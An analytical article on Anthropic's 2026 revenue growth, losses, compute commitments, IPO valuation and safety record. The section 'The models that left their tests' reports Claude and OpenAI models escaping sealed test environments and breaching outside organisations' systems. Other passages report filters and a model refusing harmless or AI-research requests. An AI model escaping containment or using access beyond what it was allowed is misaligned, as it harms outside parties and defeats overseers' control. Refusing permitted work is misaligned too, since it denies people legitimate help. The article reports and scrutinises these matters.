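If Anthropic had kept growing at its February rate, its run rate would have risen from $14 billion to about $27 trillion within a year, so the February growth rate is useful only for describing that month.

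Anthropic's growth in the third quarter annualises to 4.6-fold, while its growth in September alone annualises to 1.6-fold. The quarterly figure is higher because it includes much of the spring's growth. Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Revenue Run Rate Tops $65 Billion Ahead Of Expected IPO* (2026). At a constant $65 billion run rate, third-quarter revenue would have been $16.25 billion, 41% above the second quarter. Anthropic could therefore have reported most of its 47% quarterly growth without growing in August or September.

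Blodget's monthly rate is also sensitive to small corrections. If he compared calendar months, his September figure covers one day fewer than his August figure. Adjusting for that day would raise September's growth from 4% to about 7%, and the equivalent yearly growth from 1.6-fold to 2.4-fold.

Investors were keen to see October's run rate for this reason. Anthropic left it blank in the prospectus of 26 October and again in the first amendment a week later, as Rijo (2026) noticed in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The amendment of 10 November supplied the $81 billion figure, the last run rate Anthropic gave before its listing.

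October was clearly better than September, but one good month after two weak ones doesn't mean growth has returned to its spring pace. The three-month rate of 2.4-fold a year, which would be exceptional for any other company of this size, is probably the fairest description of Anthropic's growth in the autumn of 2026.

### Why growth slowed

Anthropic raises seasonality in the prospectus. Businesses use less AI when their employees are on holiday, so a summer lull followed by a rebound in October is roughly what one would expect. The Irish Times objects that seasonality usually appears in mature businesses, not in a company growing this fast. If seasonality explained the pattern, growth should also have jumped in September, when people came back from their August holidays, but Blodget estimates it was only 4%.

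Competition fits the timing better. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose tenfold between early August and late October, according to Hindustan Times. The blogger thezvi thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality. According to thezvi, users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, but Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic back in front. The October rebound is consistent with that account, but it covers only one month, and the rise in Codex use doesn't show how much of it would otherwise have gone to Claude.

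Some of Anthropic's biggest customers have been building their own tools. Hindustan Times reports that Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but have more recently pushed their staff towards internal alternatives. If the five largest customers halved their spending, Anthropic would lose about an eighth of its revenue, close to what it gained in October.

Other companies have started to limit what their engineers spend on AI. Early in 2026 there was a craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, and some of Anthropic's spring revenue probably came from unnecessary use. Cutting this waste would slow Anthropic's growth for a while, even if employers valued Claude as much as before. *The Anthropic Prospectus Arrives* (Damodaran, 2026) adds that some businesses moved to cheaper open-source models.

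Price cuts are the only one of these causes with a published figure. Together with contractual discounts, they reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by $600 million. Without that reduction, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers had used Claude just as much at the higher prices. Growth had fallen from 144%, so price cuts directly explain very little of the slowdown. They may matter more later. Anthropic hopes that lower prices will lead to much more use, as they seemed to do after November 2025, but its rivals' cheap models have improved greatly since then.

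Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, also blames a shortage of compute. If he is right, Anthropic had some demand it couldn't serve. Its heavy spending on short-term compute in the third quarter gives this some support, though part of that capacity may have gone to training new models.

Competition and tighter budgets look like the main causes, and the shortage of compute looks like a lesser one. No one can be sure unless Anthropic publishes usage by customer and by month.

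### Profits and losses

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, after losing about $1.7 billion in the first. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $567 million. Revenue grew 47%, but operating expenses grew 66%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

Anthropic attributes the loss mainly to two items, which Rijo quotes from the amended prospectus. The first is $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. The second is a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

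Only part of the $5.0 billion was an extra cost, because Anthropic would have had to pay something for that capacity anyway. If short-term compute costs 50% more than long-term compute (an invented figure), the extra cost was about $1.7 billion. Anthropic's preferred measure of profitability is its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out the donation charges and pay in the form of shares. Nolan reports that even this margin fell from 19% to 15%.

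According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month into 2029, or about $9.3 billion a quarter, for more short-term compute on SpaceX's Nvidia chips.

### The $104 billion net loss

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was about $104 billion, roughly three times its revenue. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that about $94.3 billion of the loss was a non-cash charge, mostly from convertible notes.

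A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Amazon, Google and others financed Anthropic partly with these notes. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can convert the loan into shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the shares triple in value, the note is worth about $3 billion. Anthropic counts the note as debt, so it has to record the $2 billion increase as a loss. A company with such notes can therefore report a bigger loss because its valuation has risen.

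The charge reflects a real cost to existing shareholders, although the company pays no cash. The lenders receive $3 billion of shares for $1 billion of cash, which leaves everybody else owning a smaller part of the company.

Excluding the revaluation, the net loss was about $9.7 billion. Operating losses account for only $1.3 billion of that, so the rest came from items outside operations. Damodaran gives an operating loss of more than $8 billion for the first half of the year, but he appears to have calculated it by subtracting the revaluation from the net loss. Anthropic's own figure is $693 million.

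### The $900 billion of commitments

Anthropic disclosed about $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases in the amendment of 2 November, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Eight days later the total was $900.9 billion. NDTV Profit reports that about $451.6 billion of this is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year on average. The rest is due as late as 2045.

Anthropic had about $230 billion in cash after its listing, enough to cover the $70.7 billion it owes in the 12 months to September 2027. Paying for the later years depends on revenue growth, because the average annual payment of $106 billion is three times its revenue for the 12 months to September 2026.

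Anthropic can leave some of its contracts early, including the SpaceX deal, which it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice. Others are much harder to leave, including a $110 billion agreement with Amazon that lasts until 2036. econjared (2026), an economics newsletter, counted $795 billion of commitments over the next ten years and classed $516 billion of that as broadly non-cancellable. But Anthropic's customers can mostly reduce their spending whenever they like.

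### The listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. They began trading on 19 November 2026 at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. The company and its founders raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, and a private sale to business partners brought in another $26 billion.

News reports give different valuations because they count different numbers of shares. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives around $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), a Financial Times article, gives $1.3 trillion at the higher closing price. At the same closing price, The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) gives $1.27 trillion for existing shares and $1.75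 trillion "fully diluted", which includes shares the company may still have to issue, for example to employees with stock options. At the offer price, these two measures come to about $1.1 trillion and $1.5 trillion.

The shares fell to $81.91 on 24 November, their first close below the $83 offer price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling* blames a wider fall in technology stocks and the unusually large number of shares on sale. *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that three investment firms, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, stayed positive. Four days of trading are very weak evidence about Anthropic's prospects, and Facebook's shares also fell below their offer price, after two days.

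### The revenue paths

Optimists and sceptics mostly agree that Anthropic must keep growing quickly to be worth its price. They disagree about how likely that is and how much of the revenue it would keep as profit. The table compares their revenue paths from a common starting point of about $53 billion for 2026, which is nine months of reported revenue plus a fourth quarter at October's run rate.

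| Path | Revenue | Average growth per year after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, third-quarter slowdown continues | $82 billion in 2027 | 53% |
| Cape Fear Advisors, slowest earlier growth rate continues | $193 billion in 2027 | 260% |
| Anthropic's reported internal forecast | $190–200 billion in 2028 | about 90% |
| Goldman Sachs | $685 billion in 2030 | about 90% |
| econjared's method, at a $1.5 trillion valuation | $479 billion in 2031 | 55% |
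| Damodaran, worst case | $200 billion in 2036 | 14% |
| Damodaran, base case | $1 trillion in 2036 | 34% |
| Damodaran, best case | $1.5 trillion in 2036 | 40% |

Cape Fear Advisors' first path already looks too low. Revenue of $82 billion in 2027 would mean Anthropic's sales barely rose above their October 2026 level.

### The optimists' case

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated Anthropic's revenue. The company's own best case for the end of 2026 was a run rate of $26 billion, but two months before the year ended, its run rate was more than three times that. Given this record, one slow quarter is weak evidence that growth is ending, especially since the following month was strong.

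Anthropic's growth has also used little cash. By June 2026, as thezvi emphasises, the company had raised $141.1 billion from investors and lenders and still held $131.7 billion. It had built a business with $11.6 billion of quarterly revenue for a net outlay of about $9.4 billion. Anthropic had raised $65 billion of the total only in May and had hardly had time to spend it, but the net outlay is still small for a business of this size.

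In the prospectus, Anthropic uses wages to estimate the size of its market, valuing the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year. Damodaran's base case of $1 trillion in revenue would be 2.5% of that. Reaching it would require growth of 34% a year for a decade. That is far below any rate Anthropic has reported, but few companies have managed it from such a large base. Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* reports that he assumed an operating margin of 27.5% and valued the company at $1.475 trillion. He later allowed for higher compute costs and stricter regulation and lowered his valuation to about $1.35 trillion, or $77 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*.

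Goldman Sachs's analysts are more optimistic about revenue. They expect $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and $442 billion in 2029 (Realtid, *Goldman Sachs enorma prognos*, 2026), and $685 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*, 2026). In this forecast, Anthropic's annual cash outflow grows to $65.7 billion in 2027, well within its reserves, and its cash flow turns positive in 2030. If revenue grows like this, the commitments that look reckless today will have secured compute that competitors can't get. Anthropic's founders concede in the prospectus that their plans "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

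Goldman was one of the two lead banks on the listing and earned more than $110 million from it, so its forecast deserves some suspicion. Its figure of $442 billion for 2029 is also much higher than Anthropic's own reported forecast, which would be about $195 billion for 2028.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that, however quickly Anthropic grew, it has made fixed commitments for years ahead based on revenue that customers can withdraw within weeks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), which is broadly favourable to the company, raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. Programmers were the first large group to find agents useful every day. If most programmers who want an agent already have one, Anthropic needs a second market of similar size before its largest bills are due.

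In Damodaran's worst case, Anthropic does not survive even though its revenue reaches $200 billion in 2036, nearly six times its revenue for the 12 months to September 2026. That growth would make an ordinary software company a success, but in this scenario compute stays scarce and expensive, and margins fall towards those of a mass-market product. He values Anthropic's equity in this case at minus $373 billion.

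econjared works backwards from the price to the revenue that would justify it:

Revenue needed in 2031 = valuation × 1.1^5 / (21.3 × 0.237)

To estimate the annual revenue Anthropic would need in five years to justify its valuation, econjared assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year, a factor of 1.1^5 over the period. The estimate values Anthropic at 21.3 times its expected annual profit, the multiple at which large technology companies trade. It also assumes a 30% operating margin and a 21% tax rate, which leave 23.7% of revenue as profit. Starting from a valuation of $2 trillion, econjared arrives at $519 billion, but the stated assumptions give about $638 billion. At the offer price of $1.5 trillion, they give about $479 billion, roughly nine times Anthropic's likely revenue for 2026.

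*‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’* (Dina, 2026) reported a still harsher assessment from the research firm New Constructs, which calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035 and that Anthropic may be worth only $144 billion. That second figure is less than the cash Anthropic held after the listing, so it makes sense only if the business and its commitments together have negative value.

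Goldman's forecast supports part of the sceptics' argument. Goldman forecasts revenue for 2030 well above what econjared's method requires for 2031, but operating profit of only $65.2 billion, a margin of about 10%. After tax and at 21.3 times profit, that would make Anthropic worth about $1.1 trillion, less than investors paid in November 2026. A buyer at $83 would need either a much better margin or investors in 2030 who pay a higher multiple because they still expect fast growth. With a 10% margin, econjared's method requires about $1.4 trillion of revenue in 2031 instead of $479 billion.

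The operating margin depends mostly on the cost of compute. Goldman expects Anthropic to spend nearly $400 billion a year on compute by 2030, or about 58% of revenue, the same share as in the third quarter of 2026. At that share, a 30% operating margin would leave 12% of revenue for salaries, cloud providers' fees and everything else.

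## Whether the growth came with the restraint Amodei described

Besides the growth record, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had been "deploying AI thoughtfully and responsibly" and would turn down some products and risks even if they made money. Responsibility has no agreed measure, but outsiders can look for cases where Anthropic turned down money it could have made.

Good evidence of restraint would be revenue the company gave up, models it delayed or limited, and commitments it kept after they became expensive. A safety policy that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence, because a company might adopt it for the publicity. Amodei was describing the nine months to October 2025, so nothing Anthropic did in 2026 can make that description true or false. Its later conduct can show whether it is keeping the promise about products it "will not build".

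| Decision | Date | Revenue at stake | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese-controlled customers | September 2025 | hundreds of millions of dollars | over $5 billion |
| Refusal of two military uses | February 2026 | a $200 million, two-year agreement, plus other government-related sales | $14 billion |
| Mythos models limited to selected partners | February to June 2026 | no figure | $14 billion in February, over $47 billion in May |

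### Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic's terms of service already barred customers in certain regions, including China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), published on 4 September, extended the ban to companies under Chinese control wherever they operate. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars and called the change the first public move of its kind by a major US AI company. If the figure was $300 million a year, Anthropic gave up about 6% of its run rate.

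That is a real sacrifice, but it came late in the period Amodei was describing. The run rate had already passed $5 billion when the ban began, so at least two-thirds of the $6 billion increase came before it. In the October statement, Anthropic said the ban was meant to keep its technology from helping China's military and intelligence services. The ban also suited a company that wanted to look patriotic in Washington. Amodei has since acknowledged that people can find an ulterior motive for any of these decisions.

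### The Pentagon

The dispute with the Pentagon is stronger evidence, because an existing customer demanded that Anthropic change its terms and the company refused. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any legal purpose, but Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in their military work.

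Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth about $100 million a year, or 0.7% of the company's run rate that month. Anthropic could have lost much more if contractors had dropped Claude altogether to be safe. Amodei said at the time that the effect of the designation was "fairly small", and revenue more than doubled in that quarter and again in the next. But he could not have known that when he refused, and he later wrote that the company's stance could have seriously damaged its future.

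The refusal was also narrow. According to Ma, Amodei said that Anthropic accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses and knew of no real case in which a user had reached its limits. He ruled out autonomous weapons only until AI becomes reliable enough.

A federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the prospectus still listed a court case over the designation as open in October, with Anthropic asking the full court for a rehearing. This is presumably a separate case, since Anthropic would have no reason to seek a rehearing of one it had won. Anthropic also warned investors that its views on safety could bring investigations or worse treatment in government contracts. That risk had already materialized, unlike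 many that companies list in a prospectus.

### The Mythos models

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser, according to thezvi's *AI #163*. Anthropic offered it first to cybersecurity companies so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June. In a reply to AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei said the company probably gave up a large part of a lead of several months by waiting.

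Amodei gave no figure for this, and Anthropic's revenue grew 2.4-fold in the second quarter, while most customers were still waiting. The company also had selfish reasons for caution. If criminals had used Mythos to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably new laws. It may also have lacked the compute to serve everyone. thezvi accepts that the sacrifices Amodei lists were costly but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

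Amodei's reply includes a less famous example of restraint. Anthropic blocks requests that might help somebody make a biological weapon, and its filters also stop many harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. The filters make Claude less useful to some of the scientists for whom Anthropic built Claude for Life Sciences, one of its products from October 2025.

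Some people in the industry think such restrictions are self-interested. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* reports complaints about a powerful Anthropic model that refuses to answer questions on AI research. Vishal Misra of Columbia University said Anthropic's warnings frighten the public, which helps the company get favourable regulation. A company spokeswoman replied that Anthropic's measures keep its models safe and stop adversaries from using them to create severe risks.

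### Changes to the safety commitments

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities and not to train or release any that passed certain risk levels without the required protections. As Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains, this could have forced Anthropic to pause while its competitors carried on.

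One change to the policy falls within the nine months Amodei was describing. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company had broken this promise. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy specifies which abilities would require ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered detailed tests for early warning signs, which were still missing.

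Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a model that worried it, but released the model without completing a step it had once promised to take first.

The change in February 2026 was much larger. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development on its own if it lacked adequate safety measures. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, described the original pledge as a promise to stop building if the technology advanced faster than the company's ability to control it. Her colleague Heidy Khlaaf said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already do.

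Amodei told Calvin the change was necessary for flexibility. Anthropic still has a scaling policy, and a spokesperson cited it in September 2026 while defending the company's safety record, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is the clearest evidence against Amodei's description. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would be expensive, and by February 2026 it would have been very expensive. Anthropic dropped the commitment in the same month that it first had Mythos-class models. It still held those models back, so the change did not end its restraint, but it did make that restraint harder for anyone else to enforce. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI cannot be built safely, but Anthropic alone would decide whether that condition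 had been met.

### The models that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, the company found that, as early as April, several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations. The damage appears to have been limited.

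Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests rather than a sign of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that claim, and Amodei told Calvin the company could have handled the letter better.

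These were internal tests, so they provide little evidence about how Anthropic deploys products to customers. They are more relevant to the "risks we will not take". Anthropic deserves credit for looking for the incidents and publishing them, though it took about three months to notice the earliest one.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a short statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories' main charge is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and "races to build it first".

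*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists signatories who rarely agree about AI, including the physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible. The Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and a co-founder of xAI, an Anthropic competitor, also signed. The number of signatories had passed 1,000 by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

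The number of names shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it doesn't make the charges true. Exame notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. Two of the charges are easy to check. Anthropic did weaken its scaling policy, and it does present AI-assisted research to investors as an advantage.

The charge that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety laws is harder to settle. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety was referring to bills in California and New York. Amodei had told Calvin a month earlier that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed. But critics had a better example in a federal bill that Anthropic drafted, which leaked in the autumn. Calvin objected that the bill would override much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a dangerous model.

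In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes a reply posted by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the bill should override state law only narrowly and that Anthropic would revise the wording. The stated aim was to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model. thezvi thought the reply dealt with details and missed the main problem, which was that Anthropic had offered Congress such a weak starting point.

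Anthropic did not immediately respond to the statement, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Amodei answered indirectly at the Nasdaq's opening bell the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its models, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe".

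### Influence or acceleration

Anthropic and its critics agree on most of these facts. They disagree about what would have happened without the company.

According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* (2023), Anthropic's founders believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, not just writing about them. Such models are expensive, so the company needs either sales or patient investors. Commercial success is also supposed to give it influence over other AI companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

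There is some evidence for this. Other leading developers published their own scaling policies after Anthropic's. When Amodei agreed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-like access, Sam Altman said OpenAI would admit them too, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A minor company would probably not have got that response. But rivals can copy Anthropic's looser rules as well as its strict ones, and the February change gave every other developer an excuse not to promise a pause.

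Amodei concedes the critics' central point, that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks the influence that comes with being ahead is worth it. Tegmark disagrees. He told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of extinction in public while "driving the race" in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that the company and OpenAI cared more about beating each other than about safety. In a debate that Albergotti described the week before Amodei's growth claim, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, argued that if a company this worried about AI builds it anyway, everybody else can feel entitled to build it too.

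Some of the critics' best evidence comes from the prospectus. thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is to have its models build their successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Mint reports that Anthropic calls this a "virtuous cycle", since each version of Claude can help to build the next. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development, up from zero in February. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* explains that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of Claude's help.

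Anthropic has also reported that between 6% and 12% of its computing resources, depending on the type of research, went towards safety monitoring (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The company spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Applying the percentages to that sum gives roughly $360 million to $710 million over the six months, or 2% to 4% of revenue.

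Whether this share of compute is large depends on what it is used for. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working at any one time in August, and it would need to do some of the monitoring just to use them. Some safety research also needs skilled people more than chips, so a share of compute could understate the effort. The same figure from OpenAI or Google would give a point of comparison, and Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measures.

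Critics find it hard to reconcile the company's research plans with its calls for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 two Anthropic authors wrote about how quickly the company's models were taking over its own coding, and that the company urged an industry-wide pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, made a milder proposal, asking companies to slow the improvement of their models without halting training. Anthropic committed to only one of the proposal's three steps on its own, the embedded evaluators. The other two were coordination among companies in democratic countries and then agreements with governments such as China's. In November, Amodei proposed legal limits on the pace of development and called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

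A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Suppose Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months (an invented figure) and stops development for a year. The most advanced AI in the world is then delayed by only about three months, because the rival catches up and keeps going. If all the leading companies stop, the delay is a full year.

Every leading company can use this argument, which weakens it. It also depends on OpenAI's speed being fixed, although OpenAI hurries partly because Anthropic is ahead. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI might feel less pressure, or it might take Anthropic's customers and use the money to go faster. Nobody has good evidence on which is more likely. Anthropic's revenue can't settle the question, because one would expect rapid growth whether the company is making the industry more cautious or more hurried.

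Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the September proposal, so Anthropic's size did get competitors to listen. Trump rejected the proposal. Alberto notes that some readers took the essay for marketing ahead of the share sale, while others thought it asked for far too little. If the evaluators can publish their findings, these should be better evidence than anyone's reading of Amodei's motives.

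They may also see how Anthropic behaves when a delay would hurt its share price. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests against its social mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. But Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could together neutralise the trust in a dispute over whether a model was safe to release (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

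Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters through a single special share, so they can delay a model even if outside shareholders object. The company's spending commitments are a harder problem for them, since many of those payments fall due whether or not Anthropic has a new model to sell.
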